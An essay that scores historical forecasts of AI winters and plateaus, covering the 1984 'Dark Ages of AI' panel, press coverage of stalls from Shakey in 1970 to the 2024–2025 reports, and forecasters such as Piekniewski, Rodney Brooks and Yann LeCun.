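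Ron Ohlander managed AI funding at DARPA, which made him an adjacent expert. He expected a shakeout "in the not too distant future" among AI machine makers and expert system companies. He thought the government would keep paying, and would probably pay more as interest in applications grew. He based this on about three years at the Naval Electronic Systems Command, where practically every computer project he looked at had run into trouble, but the Navy had kept buying because a few important projects succeeded.

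Someone in the audience asked Ohlander about DARPA's speech recognition programme of the early 1970s, which the agency had cut back sharply after people judged it a failure. Ohlander had not been there then, but he understood that the agency had sacrificed the programme to newer projects. He put the chances of a similar cut happening again at "nil", partly because the head of DARPA was enthusiastic about AI. He had a stake in this answer, since it would have been hard for him to tell an audience of grant holders and contractors that his own programme was in danger.

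B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University, one of the few academics there without a business interest, expected an "AI dusk" in which the bubble would shrink instead of bursting. He compared AI to biotechnology, where companies had made extravagant claims a few years earlier but had mostly gone back to solid research. He hoped that some AI techniques would become ordinary products while researchers kept working on the hard problems. He expected the next four or five years to be among the most exciting for research.

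The transcript of Chandrasekaran's remarks contains obvious errors. One sentence has him call AI both the "most profound" and the "most performed" change in human understanding. His general argument is clear enough to score, but a single phrase such as "AI dusk" is weak evidence on its own.

John McDermott, who built R1, doubted that disappointed people would withdraw their support. He considered four mistaken expectations: that AI programs could do almost anything, that a day's training was enough to build one, that every project would succeed, and that a finished system would never make mistakes. In each case, he thought, customers would simply become better informed. Someone who hoped for a marvel and got something helpful would still be pleased. He had a commercial interest in this being true. According to Phillips, he had co-founded Carnegie Group in 1983, and DEC had paid $2 million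 for a 10% stake in 1984.

Mitch Waldrop of *Science* magazine was the panel's only outsider. He thought excessive expectations "might be less of a problem than you really imagine". When he talked to members of the public about particular uses, such as teaching machines, he had to persuade them to expect more. He doubted that sensational stories had much effect on serious decision makers, and he thought researchers should pay more attention to people's fears of surveillance and unemployment.

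### Remarks from the floor

Several people in the audience challenged the optimists on facts. One asked whether anyone could name a successful expert system other than R1, which was becoming "ancient history". John McDermott listed several but admitted he did not know how much money most of them saved. He predicted the list would be much longer in a few years. Another speaker told him that companies whose staff had learned AI from a book and a tutorial did have high expectations and held much of the money.

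A man from one of the fifty largest American companies tried to reassure Schank. His AI group had four members, knew very little about AI and would choose only modest projects. He expected steady demand of this kind to flatten the cycle of boom and bust. His company was already trying to drop the term "AI". Drew McDermott had described such renaming as coming at the end of a disaster, but at least one company had begun it during the boom. Schank said he wished he could follow up in two years.

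The most useful forecast from the floor came from a mathematician. In the early 1960s, American universities could not produce mathematics PhDs fast enough, which led many students to start training. By the late 1960s, many of the new PhDs could not find jobs in mathematics. The speaker had seen similar cycles in aerospace and engineering, and thought AI had "a potential bust coming" that would force some people out, although the field would survive and grow. This forecast took the outside view, so it required no opinion about expert systems.

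Ohlander's argument from Navy contracts was also an outside view, but it drew on different cases. Military buyers need computers and will pay for several attempts to get them, whereas fashionable research fields attract money and students that can go elsewhere. AI in 1984 was both a military purchase and a fashionable field, and it was hard to know beforehand which comparison would be more accurate. Chandrasekaran at least gave a reason for comparing AI to biotechnology rather than to the failure of machine translation. He thought AI now rested on more ideas than translation had.

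### The bust of 1987 to about 1993

The makers of Lisp machines suffered first. Phillips put their market at about $200 million in 1986, with 58 per cent going to Symbolics and 13 per cent to Lisp Machines Inc. Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy on 1 April 1987. General-purpose workstations from firms such as Sun ran Lisp less conveniently but cost about half as much, and they improved every year because their makers sold far more of them.

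Symbolics signed ten-year leases on extra offices in 1986. It began laying people off the next year. By then, the price of its machines had fallen from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. The company briefly returned to profit, but in 1991 a new chief executive started selling off parts of it.

Expert systems had different problems. A customer who bought a shell still had to pay for the most expensive part, collecting the knowledge and turning it into rules. Senator adds that the finished systems gave unreliable answers at the edges of their subject, could not learn, and often handled only a small part of a professional's job. A doctor, for example, spends little of the day on difficult diagnoses.

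The rules also needed constant attention. Haigh reports that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, including R1. Few companies could afford this, especially as a shortage of specialists had pushed up wages.

The industry sold much less than people had expected, but it did not disappear. Forecasts made in 1986 for the 1990 AI market ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, while Phillips gives actual revenue of around $400 million. Carnegie Group had never made a profit by 1989, but a new president turned it around, and it sold shares to the public in 1995. All four leading shell companies still existed in some form in 1999, though according to Senator none does today.

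DARPA made deep cuts to its AI funding after Jacob Schwartz took over the responsible office in 1987. Schwartz thought that AI was not the next big advance in computing. The agency abandoned its self-driving land vehicle at the end of that year and shifted its focus to high-performance computers for numerical work. Haigh also blames general budget cuts under President Reagan. Some of the research did well, notably speech recognition, and Carnegie Mellon's work on vehicles became an important foundation for later self-driving cars.

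Japan's project continued until 1992 and supported researchers for years, but it did not produce computers that could converse or reason like people. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the slump was not worldwide.

Haigh overstates the case in writing that by the end of the decade the disaster was happening "just as described" by Drew McDermott. The five years covered by McDermott's scenario ended in August 1989. By then Strategic Computing had shrunk badly, but Japan had not pulled out, most of the leading start-ups were still trading and researchers could still get grants. In 1990 Texas Instruments, one of the companies he had imagined losing interest, joined Carnegie Group and others in a new project on knowledge-based software. The full worst case did not happen, but the milder version, which he had also called unlikely, did.

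### Scoring the panel

The table scores what each person said in August 1984 against events up to about 1993. The last row is for the mathematician, who was not on the panel.

| Speaker | Event | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew McDermott, insider | Right that total collapse was unlikely; wrong about a milder bust | Five years was a good horizon | Partly right; expectations were too high, but he did not discuss costs |
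| Schank, insider | Right about a bust; mostly wrong if "dark ages" meant an end to good research | No date | Half right; companies lacked skilled staff, but there is little sign that their complaints caused the cuts |
| Ohlander, adjacent expert | Right about companies; wrong about government money | Right; the first big failure came within three years | Wrong about funding; he gave little reason for the shakeout |
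| Chandrasekaran, insider | Partly right; the field survived, but "dusk" was too mild for many firms | Roughly right about four or five good years for research | Mostly right; people oversold weak theories, and useful techniques became ordinary software |
| John McDermott, insider | Wrong about continued support; right that more systems would come into use | "A few more years" was right for the systems | Wrong; many customers learned the limits of the technology and left |
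| Waldrop, outsider | Mostly wrong | No date | Partly right; he saw that the public's expectations were modest, but companies mattered more |
| Mathematician on the floor, outsider | Right about a bust and about survival | No date for the bust | Plausible but general; other fields had overexpanded |

Schank has the best claim to have forecast the bust. He knew how few trained researchers there were, so he could tell that many corporate groups must consist of beginners, which Waldrop could not easily have seen from outside. But it remains doubtful that those groups' failure led to the DARPA cuts. Haigh cites disappointing projects, budget pressure and a change of priorities, but does not mention company presidents complaining to the Defense Department. The companies hurt the industry more directly, by not buying more software.

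Schank's predictions about the science were less accurate. He admitted that Eugene Charniak, a fellow AI researcher, had told him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had expected to solve his problems in ten years, and now thought he might not solve them even in fifty. Programs that can read a story and discuss it arrived in about forty years, through methods he was not using. He did mention that systems might learn their knowledge "on their own", but he expected an enormous amount of engineering either way.

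Ohlander's forecast of a shakeout was the most specific on the panel, and it was correct about both kinds of company. He was wrong about DARPA, the subject he knew best. In the 1970s, as he understood it, DARPA had sacrificed speech research to newer interests. He put the chance of a repeat at "nil", but after 1987 DARPA did much the same to AI as a whole, in favour of high-performance computing. If "nil" means a probability of zero, and the cuts count as the same kind of event, his squared error is 1, the worst possible. He could fairly reply that speech research itself survived this time. But he had cited the enthusiasm of DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, which was a poor basis for certainty because directors change. Cooper left in 1985.

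John McDermott's prediction that there would soon be many more working systems came true. A conference for AI applications that accepted only systems already in use began in 1989, and Senator counts 30 papers in its first year. Yet support for the field was falling at the same time, so useful products were not enough to protect it. McDermott's list of four expectations left out the cost of keeping a system up to date, and his own R1 became one of the best examples of that cost.

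The four insiders had all built AI programs or studied how to build them, yet their forecasts ranged from doomsday to hardly any trouble, so closeness to the work cannot explain much of the difference. Commercial interest does not explain it neatly either, because both Schank and John McDermott had companies. It may matter that Schank's newest company did not depend on AI, while John McDermott's sold expert systems.

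None of the speakers in the transcript mentioned neural networks, although the training method that revived them became popular only two years later. This omission was normal at the time; Haigh notes that Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed networks in two sentences. The panel treated the future of AI as a question of expert systems, research money and the supply of PhDs, so even its best forecasts have little bearing on whether machines would stop improving.

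### How the legend grew

Marvin Minsky was not on the 1984 panel. The transcript mentions him only because Waldrop had met him that week at a seminar that Isaac Asimov organised in New York state. *This week in The History of AI* tells the usual story, which is that Minsky and Roger Schank warned of a coming winter at the 1984 meeting and that events soon proved them right. Minsky voiced similar doubts elsewhere, which may explain why the story includes him.

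Some versions replace Minsky with John McDermott. This is a worse mistake, because he spent his whole talk arguing that the feared loss of support was unlikely. The confusion is understandable, since the panel included another McDermott, who had described the disaster.

Schank described a chain reaction that ran through corporate laboratories and the Defense Department. Another popular version instead has the speakers predicting that pessimism would spread from researchers to the press and then to funders, until serious research stopped. But Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and said it made no difference what the public read in *Time* or *Newsweek*. The panel did not coin the term "AI winter" either, as Drew McDermott said that some people already used it.

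Hindsight probably also helped make Drew McDermott's worst case look like a prediction. It is vivid and quotable, and its time limit happened to include the start of the bust. *A History of AI* uses it to introduce the collapse. McDermott said in only one sentence that he did not expect it to happen, and a reader who knows about 1987 can easily treat that sentence as politeness. That sentence should count as his forecast, because it is the only place where he said how likely the disaster was.

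### Can a warning be wrong?

It may seem unfair to grade Drew McDermott as if he had bet on a bust, because he was trying to prevent one. Garvy (2018) points out in *Broken Promises* that a promise commits the speaker to doing something. A warning asks the listener to act, and it can be sensible even when the danger is improbable, as with advice to insure a house against fire. If a bust would cost the field twenty times as much as preventing it, a 10 per cent chance is enough to justify the effort.

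A successful warning also damages its author's score. Suppose a forecaster correctly puts the chance of a bust at 60 per cent if nobody acts. If nobody does, the expected Brier score is

0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24.

Now suppose that people listen, and their efforts reduce the chance to 20 per cent. The expected score becomes

0.2 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.32.

If a warning helps people avert an AI winter, the forecaster looks less accurate. Lighthill had the opposite problem: his forecast could look more accurate because funders acted on it.

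It is fairest to score the stated probability and judge the advice separately. Drew McDermott's advice was good, but his forecast of a milder bust was poor, though not disastrous. If "not very likely" means 20 per cent, the squared error is 0.64. Someone who knew nothing about expert systems but counted one winter in the four five-year periods since 1965 would have said 25 per cent and scored slightly better. Schank's "yes" might mean 80 per cent, which would give an error of 0.04, but he was answering a question about doomsday, and part of his warning depended on whether researchers went back to science.

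The industry showed little sign of having listened to the panel's warnings, so we also can't say that they failed as forecasts because people acted on them. In 1986, two years after the panel, the consulting firm Arthur D. Little made the $12 billion forecast for 1990, and Symbolics was renting offices for growth that never came.

A warning without a probability is almost impossible to refute, because its author can claim to have predicted the bust if it comes or to have helped prevent it if it does not. Complaints about hype are also weak forecasts because they fit almost any boom. *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (2019), a blog post, found that much of the transcript read as if it had been written 35 years later. Many researchers in 2019 felt the same unease, but a much larger boom followed.

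## Do journalists see a stall before the researchers do?

Mitch Waldrop, the only journalist on the 1984 panel, expected less trouble than Schank or Ohlander did. Other journalists published earlier and better warnings, but mostly got them from worried researchers. Since 1970 the press has amplified booms and raised several false alarms, and it was slow to notice the bust of 1987.

### Shakey in *Life*

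*Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) introduced readers of *Life* to a robot at the Stanford Research Institute in November 1970. A scientist typed an order to push a block off a platform. The robot rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looked into each room until it found the platform, fetched a ramp, pushed it into place, drove up and pushed the block off. Darrach got gooseflesh when he realised that the robot was "thinking the same thing I am thinking".

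Bertram Raphael, one of the project's leaders, later said his team never demonstrated anything for Darrach, because they were changing computer systems throughout his visit. Muehlhauser, who quotes this denial, also cites the historian Crevier's remark that the robot could barely manage a straight corridor. However, *1967*, a page on the robot-history site Cyberneticzoo, has pictures of the robot tackling the ramp and platform in October 1969, so the task itself was real. If Raphael was right, Darrach presented an earlier achievement as something he had seen himself.

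Darrach also wrote that the robot, Shakey, could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth if it had the right equipment, and that a few more equations would let it recognise a familiar face. He expected the chess program Mac Hack to "master the masters" in four or five years, but programs did not reach master level until the early 1980s. He misspelt Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

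These mistakes make it easier to believe Minsky's denial that he had predicted a machine of average human intelligence in "three to eight years". But Muehlhauser found only second-hand reports of Minsky's long rebuttal, so we do not know exactly what he denied. The quotation's optimism resembles that of his 1967 forecast, though the dates differ.

According to Darrach, other researchers often said it would take 15 years, and all of them agreed that such a machine would come. In Michie's poll two years later, about 40 per cent of respondents expected it to take more than 50 years. Darrach either spoke mainly to optimists or gave them most of the space. He mentioned that many computer scientists dismissed talk of independent machines as "cybernetic hoopla", but added that most of these sceptics were engineers preoccupied with hardware.

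Darrach's article also reported, however, that computers translated badly and that no program could cope with a large vocabulary. Papert told him it took a page of instructions to explain to a machine that Mary had not eaten her little lamb. A sceptical reader could have used these details to make a decent forecast of a stall, but *Life* advertised the "fearsome reality of a machine with a mind of its own". The cuts at the leading laboratories came within about four years of the article.

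### Doubts in *Fortune*

*Fortune*'s coverage was more careful during the next boom. Muehlhauser quotes two articles by the same writer, published in 1982 and 1984. The first opened with the question of whether researchers were about to make a breakthrough, but most of it described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. The writer warned of the "first-step fallacy", the belief that success with a simple system is the first step towards a practical, intelligent machine.

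Patrick Winston, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* that researchers had exaggerated more and more when money was short. He worried that a fad would now create "romantic expectations" and lead to "great disappointment, as happened before". The bust began five years later, partly because of inflated expectations. Winston's warning was good, but it is hard to score because he gave no date or probability.

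In the 1984 article, Minsky and Schank argued that expert systems mostly used 20-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. They thought real advances would need breakthroughs. The writer correctly concluded that expert systems would improve on human experts only in a few very specialised jobs. Minsky and Schank had a stake in this argument, since they were doing the sort of basic research they said the field needed.

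*Fortune*'s readers therefore heard about the weaknesses of expert systems about three years before the industry's first big failures. But the researchers were the magazine's sources, so it was not ahead of them. Its phrase for expert systems, the "biggest technology craze since genetic engineering", could also be read as praise. Athanasiou quoted it in *Mind Games* to show how far AI had risen since people called it a "scientific con game".

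### Reporting the bust of 1987

Much of the press was less consistent than *Fortune*. Phillips collected coverage of the AI industry and found that it swung between boom and doom every year or so. To compare the headlines with the companies' results, we also need to know when the losses began. In *Re: Symbolics stock*, Horton (1988) shared with an online discussion group an article from *The Institute*, a news supplement from the engineering society IEEE. By then Symbolics, the largest maker of Lisp machines, had reported six quarterly losses in a row, which puts the first in the second half of 1986.

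| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1985 | A writer in *Financial World* warns against reliving the hype of the 1950s |
| February 1985 | The *San Francisco Chronicle* reports that AI is out of favour with venture capitalists |
| August 1985 | The *Chronicle* lists AI among the areas most likely to grow fast |
| February 1986 | *Business Week* features the "hot startups" selling expert systems |
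| March 1986 | The *Wall Street Journal* reports that AI stocks are prospering, though some analysts advise caution |
| Second half of 1986 | Symbolics starts losing money |
| April 1987 | Lisp Machines Inc. files for bankruptcy |
| May 1988 | *The Institute* reports the slump on its front page |
| July 1990 | The *Wall Street Journal* reports "slow growth and big cutbacks" |

The warnings of early 1985 came well before the losses, but anyone who relied on the *Chronicle* would have changed their mind by August. Phillips writes that the press in some respects "created and then destroyed" the industry. The claim that it destroyed the industry is doubtful, because she also says that the magazines turned against AI after the market did. The claim that it created the industry is more plausible, because companies bought products because of the hype, although Waldrop doubts the influence of sensational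 stories.

Trade reporters noticed the trouble fairly quickly. An undated Tech Monitor report, probably from around the start of 1987, said Symbolics was laying off 160 people, 17 per cent of its workforce. The writer blamed software companies such as Carnegie Group, which were rewriting their products in C, a common programming language, so that customers no longer needed a special computer. In February 1988, the *Spang Robinson Report, V4 N2*, an industry newsletter, reported that the insurer Equitable Life had disbanded its research group, including its AI staff, and that many AI programmers from financial firms were sending out their CVs.

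General magazines were slower to see a stall. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, from about 1987, carried the subheading "Suddenly, artificial intelligence produces some results". Its sources included the executives in charge of AI at IBM and Du Pont. IBM had 50 systems running and expected the number to double each year, while Du Pont had 200 and expected 2,000 by 1990. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, Du Pont had only 100 in use by 1988, with 500 more in development.

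*Time* may still have been right about the customers. Du Pont's executive explained that even sophisticated systems now ran on personal computers, which was good for Du Pont but very bad for companies that sold Lisp machines. A reporter who interviewed only satisfied users could easily miss a bust among their suppliers.

*A Discipline Seeks to Grasp the Fleeting Silicon Logician* (*Insight*, February 1988) made a different mistake by missing the commercial bust, though it picked up researchers' fears of a capability plateau. It said expert system shells had "great appeal in the marketplace" when the main companies selling them were losing money and cutting staff. It also reported that many researchers were deeply discouraged about language, and that some expected only slow progress until scientists understood other areas of thought better. Those fears were reasonable for the programs of the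 time, although later systems learned to handle language before scientists had a theory of thought.

Some reporters treated business failures as evidence about the technology. Another undated report from Tech Monitor covers Teknowledge, which had lost $6.7 million in a quarter on sales of $3.8 million and was cutting 60 of its 200 employees. The writer called the "slow progress" of AI the biggest disappointment of the mid-1980s. The company blamed falling sales of its tools, high costs and price competition, none of which shows that AI research had slowed.

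*The Institute* quoted Thomas Martin, who directed the AI programme at the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. He said AI had turned out to be less widely applicable than people had believed in 1984 or 1985. Two years earlier, his firm had forecast a $12 billion market for 1990. Reporters cited the firm as an authority during both the boom and the bust.

John Markoff wrote in the *New York Times* that bringing AI to market had proved "far more difficult than had been anticipated". Aventine's *Artificial Intelligence / Timeline* quotes this as a judgment on the boom. Markoff joined the paper in 1988, when Symbolics had already been losing money for more than a year. Public pessimism outlasted the slump. The encyclopedia article *AI winter* quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks complaining in 2002 about the "stupid myth" that AI had failed.

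### The winter articles of 2018 to 2020

The next wave of stories about a stall came during a boom. By June 2018, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had been the hottest thing in AI for five years, according to a *New York Times* article reprinted in the Las Vegas Sun (2018). Google, Facebook and Microsoft had invested heavily in it.

Self-driving cars gave reporters their best reason for doubt. In 2018, Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* noted that Elon Musk had promised a fully autonomous car on the road that year, while General Motors was aiming for 2019 and Ford for 2021. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona that March. The article's sources included Filip Piekniewski, an AI researcher who thought deep learning had slowed, and Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon.

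Moore said that for driverless cars to be ready in the early 2020s, the number of times a human safety driver had to step in would need to fall by more than 60 per cent every year. It was falling by 20 per cent in some years and by less than 10 in others. A yearly fall of 60 per cent leaves about 1 per cent of the interventions after five years (0.4<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.01), while a yearly fall of 20 per cent leaves about 33 per cent and takes almost 21 years to reach 1 per cent.

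Moore was right that the carmakers' timetables were unrealistic. But in October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a taxi service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix, and it later expanded to other cities. Waymo had made the problem easier by limiting where the cars could go. A delay to self-driving cars was also weak evidence for a winter across AI.

In January 2020 the BBC asked researchers whether another AI winter was about to begin, and Mind Matters' *So Is an AI Winter Really Coming This Time?* quotes several of their answers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that companies with an interest in hype had somewhat overstated what AI could do. Gary Marcus of New York University said that current techniques "can only carry us so far". Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University reported "a general feeling of plateau", and an anonymous researcher said that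 people were becoming especially sceptical about human-level AI.

Bengio was criticising publicity, Marcus thought a method was running out, and Rieser was describing her colleagues' mood. None of them is quoted giving a date or predicting that funding would collapse. A headline about a winter makes their different points look like the same forecast.

The articles were about the whole field, so no single laboratory had a specific accusation to answer. As forecasts of an AI winter, they were wrong. In May 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent text on many subjects, and investment in AI grew enormously over the next few years.

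Brendan Dixon, writing in *Mind Matters*, did not expect a winter either. He thought deep learning would last as a useful way of matching patterns, but he also wrote that nothing "even close to surpassing human intelligence" was coming. Dixon was a former practitioner who had built an expert system at IBM in the 1980s, but he was writing for an organisation that openly promotes "human exceptionalism", so his audience would welcome this conclusion.

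### The reports of November 2024

Three news organisations reported slowing gains at the leading laboratories within a week in November 2024. Their reporters had much better access than most of their predecessors. On 9 November, The Information published *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows*. Unnamed employees had told its reporters that OpenAI's next model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some doubted it was reliably better at tasks such as coding.

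Two days later Reuters reported that laboratories were looking for new methods because making models bigger was bringing disappointing results. Some of its sources were unnamed, but one was Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who had left the company earlier that year. On 13 November, Bloomberg reported that new models at Google and Anthropic had also fallen short of what people inside the companies had hoped for.

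The companies disclosed little in reply. Google told Bloomberg that it was pleased with its progress. Anthropic declined to comment but pointed to a podcast on which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that scaling would probably continue to work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on social media that "there is no wall". All three were spending or raising billions of dollars, so their confidence was weak evidence.

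The reporters seem to have been right about Orion. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and many users found it only modestly better for a much higher price. But in December 2024 the company had already announced o3, which was trained to reason at length before answering and made large gains in mathematics and coding. The Information and Reuters had both described this approach as a way around the problem. A close reader of their articles would have expected a change of method, though someone who saw only the headlines might have expected a plateau, which did not come.

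The argument returned after GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, disappointed many people. Within a week the *New Yorker* published *What If A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* by Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who does not build AI models. His sources included long-standing critics such as Marcus. Newport argued that companies had switched from building much bigger models to refining existing ones, which would probably bring smaller improvements.

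Altman admitted that OpenAI had handled the release badly, but told reporters that the company had better models and lacked the computing capacity to offer them. Outsiders could not check this claim at the time, and it suited a company that wanted to build more data centres. But AI did get much better over the following year. Newport had phrased his title as a question and hedged his conclusions, so he was less wrong than someone who had announced a plateau. Still, readers who took his article as a forecast got a false alarm.

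### How an insider's doubt becomes a headline

Most of these stall stories began with somebody in or near the field. Reporters chose whom to call and which remarks to use, and sometimes agreed not to name the speaker. The story can then look like an outsider's judgement of the field even when it is a selection of insiders' opinions.

Anonymity is most useful when a source knows something the public does not. OpenAI's employees could not have safely criticised an unreleased model under their own names, and no outsider could have tested it. The BBC's anonymous researcher gave only a general impression of the mood, which other researchers were already giving under their own names.

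Readers of an anonymous forecast cannot tell whether the source worked on the disappointing model or on a rival project in the same company. They also cannot look up the source's earlier forecasts, so an anonymous pessimist can be wrong three times without getting the reputation a named one would.

Journalists also leave out context. A model that "falls short of expectations" may still be a big improvement if the expectations were very high. *Popular Science* ended its article about whether another AI winter was coming with a quote from Yann LeCun, Facebook's former AI director, who said that winters had come "because people claimed things they couldn't deliver". He had said this to *IEEE Spectrum* in 2015, about past winters, but in the article it sounded like a warning about 2018.

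The number of sources in an article is a poor guide to how common their opinion is. If only 50 of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers think progress is stalling, a reporter can still find ten who say so. Several articles in the same week may also draw on the same people, or on people who have been talking to one another.

Suppose the chance of a stall is 20 per cent, and that reporters would find enough disappointed insiders for a story 90 per cent of the time if a stall was coming and 50 per cent of the time if it was not. After such a story appears, the chance of a stall is

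(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.31.

The story is worth taking seriously, but a stall is still less likely than not. These figures are invented. A leak with specific test results should count for more than a complaint about the mood. Reporters could make their sources' doubts much easier to judge by asking each source how likely a stall is, and by when.

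## Who has been right about plateaus in the deep learning era?

Most of the named forecasters who warned of a slowdown between 2018 and 2026 were wrong if they meant that AI would stop improving, but several meant something narrower. Scaling means improving neural networks by training bigger ones on more data with more computing power. A model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as it grows, but each further fall takes several times as much computation. Someone who says scaling is over may mean that AI has reached a plateau, that investors are about to withdraw, that one training method has stopped producing gains, or that language models will never reach general intelligence. A person can believe either of the last two and still expect years of rapid progress.

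### A winter forecast from 2018

Filip Piekniewski, whom *Popular Science* interviewed, had published his own forecast, *AI winter is well on its way*, on 28 May 2018. It argued that the optimistic story about deep learning was beginning to crack, most visibly in self-driving cars. Piekniewski was an insider who researched computer vision at Koh Young Research America, according to the Data Science at Home podcast *Get ready for AI winter* (2018). He was also promoting his own rival design, the Predictive Vision Model.

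Piekniewski's main technical claim was that deep learning did not scale. He made the argument in a post that VentureBeat reprinted as *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018). AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the boom in 2012, had about 60 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Piekniewski guessed that the biggest networks of 2018 had at least a thousand times as many, but doubted that they were even a hundred times as capable. Image recognition had mostly stopped improving at about 100 times AlexNet's computing power. The projects that used far more, such as AlphaGo Zero, played games, where a program can generate as much data as it needs.

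Piekniewski also took a drop in Andrew Ng's tweeting as a sign of fading confidence. Ng, a prominent deep learning researcher, had posted 0.80 times a day in 2016 but only 0.26 times a day by May 2018. This was poor evidence, since Ng was busy starting companies.

Piekniewski was "pretty positive" that an AI winter was coming, "perhaps sooner rather than later", but said that nobody could predict when, just as nobody could predict the date of a stock market crash. His October follow-up, *AI winter - update*, quoted François Chollet, who created a popular deep learning software library. Chollet thought progress was the slowest in five years, although about a hundred times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014. Piekniewski also wrote that *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that gives players few rewards to learn from, remained unsolved, but within days he added that OpenAI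 had solved it.

OpenAI published its first GPT model two weeks after the May post. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, almost 3,000 times as many as AlexNet, and could attempt many tasks it hadn't been specifically trained to do. Piekniewski's evidence about images was reasonable, but he applied it to deep learning in general. He mentioned machine translation only as a heavy user of computing power, although Google's translation researchers had already invented the transformer, the network design that GPT uses. He was closer to right when he proposed training networks to predict whatever they would perceive next, which language models do with text.

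No AI winter has come in the eight years since. If "sooner rather than later" meant within five years and "pretty positive" meant 90 per cent confident, his squared error is 0.81.

Many better-known researchers also underestimated what larger networks would do. In December 2019 Yoshua Bengio complained to *Wired* that a system with superhuman skill at one video game could not play any other (quoted in Mind Matters, 2019). He was right about the systems of the day, but GPT-3 appeared six months later. Gwern (2022) recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that even then the consensus was "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper", the title of a blog post by nostalgebraist. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who did not work at a laboratory, had argued in 2020 that scaling would continue to work, so at least one outsider read the evidence better than many researchers did.

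Ng's company was also right. Its 2019 newsletter *AI Winter Sets In* found little sign of a winter despite the title, even though DeepMind had cost its parent company $570 million. The company's business was teaching deep learning, so it would have been unlikely to announce a winter. Talk of a winter returned at the start of 2022, as Loukides (2023) recalls in *Digesting 2022*, but ChatGPT came out that November.

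### Rodney Brooks's scorecards

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who complained in 2002 about the myth that AI had failed, has kept the most useful personal record of forecasts. He published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded it every year since. He built robots at MIT and cofounded several companies that sell them, so he is an insider in robotics but an adjacent expert on language models.

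*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) reprints Brooks's 2018 predictions. He expected the popular press to run stories by 2020 saying that the era of deep learning was over, and the articles about an AI winter from 2018 to 2020 came close enough. His most important prediction about the technology itself, rather than press coverage, was that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027.

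In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts this prediction as correct because language models became the next big thing in 2023. He admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea that language models would be the answer. But he also explains that they use deep networks with many more layers than before. That makes them a success of deep learning, so he should get credit for the date but not for predicting something "beyond" deep learning.

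In many of his other predictions, Brooks said that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a forecast fails only if the technology arrives before that year, so a pessimist is scored as correct however late it arrives. He predicted that before 2028 no robot would be able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, and none in regular use would be able to carry a parcel from a van into a house. In mid-2026 he declared both predictions safe. He now thinks he was too optimistic about robots, and the lack of convincing demonstrations supports him.

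Brooks's pessimism about self-driving taxis is harder to defend. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. On an ordinary reading, Waymo's service in San Francisco has already proved him wrong. Brooks objects that remote staff advise the cars in confusing situations. During a power cut in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for help at dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions. His objection is fair, but accepting it lets him decide what counts as driverless when judging his own forecast.

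His warnings about money are much less precise. In January 2024 he warned that "there may be yet another AI winter" just around the corner, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). The boom grew instead. In January 2026 he wrote that more training does not necessarily make language models better, and that the hype did not guarantee that the next decade's results would repay the investment. His point about training was badly timed, because OpenAI's basic training began to improve much faster within weeks. His point about the investment can't be judged until about 2036.

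### Language models and general intelligence

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He helped invent the kind of network that Piekniewski criticised, but he considers language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He prefers systems that learn how the physical world behaves, partly from video, and left Meta to start a company that builds them. He is therefore an adjacent expert on language models, with a stake in a rival method.

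LeCun has made some testable claims. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Language models were answering questions about this kind of situation correctly by early 2023.

From 2023 he also used a mathematical argument in his talks. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose each token has a probability *ε* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is

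(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *ε* = 0.01 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 0.00004, or 1 in 23,000. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

The formula is correct if errors are independent and permanent, but a model that reasons at length can notice a mistake and go back. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete by how long the task would take a skilled person. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a discussion from early 2026, put the growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. The models must be making fewer mistakes or recovering from more of them, and either is enough to defeat the argument. LeCun could reply that training models to reason was the redesign, though they still write one token at a time.

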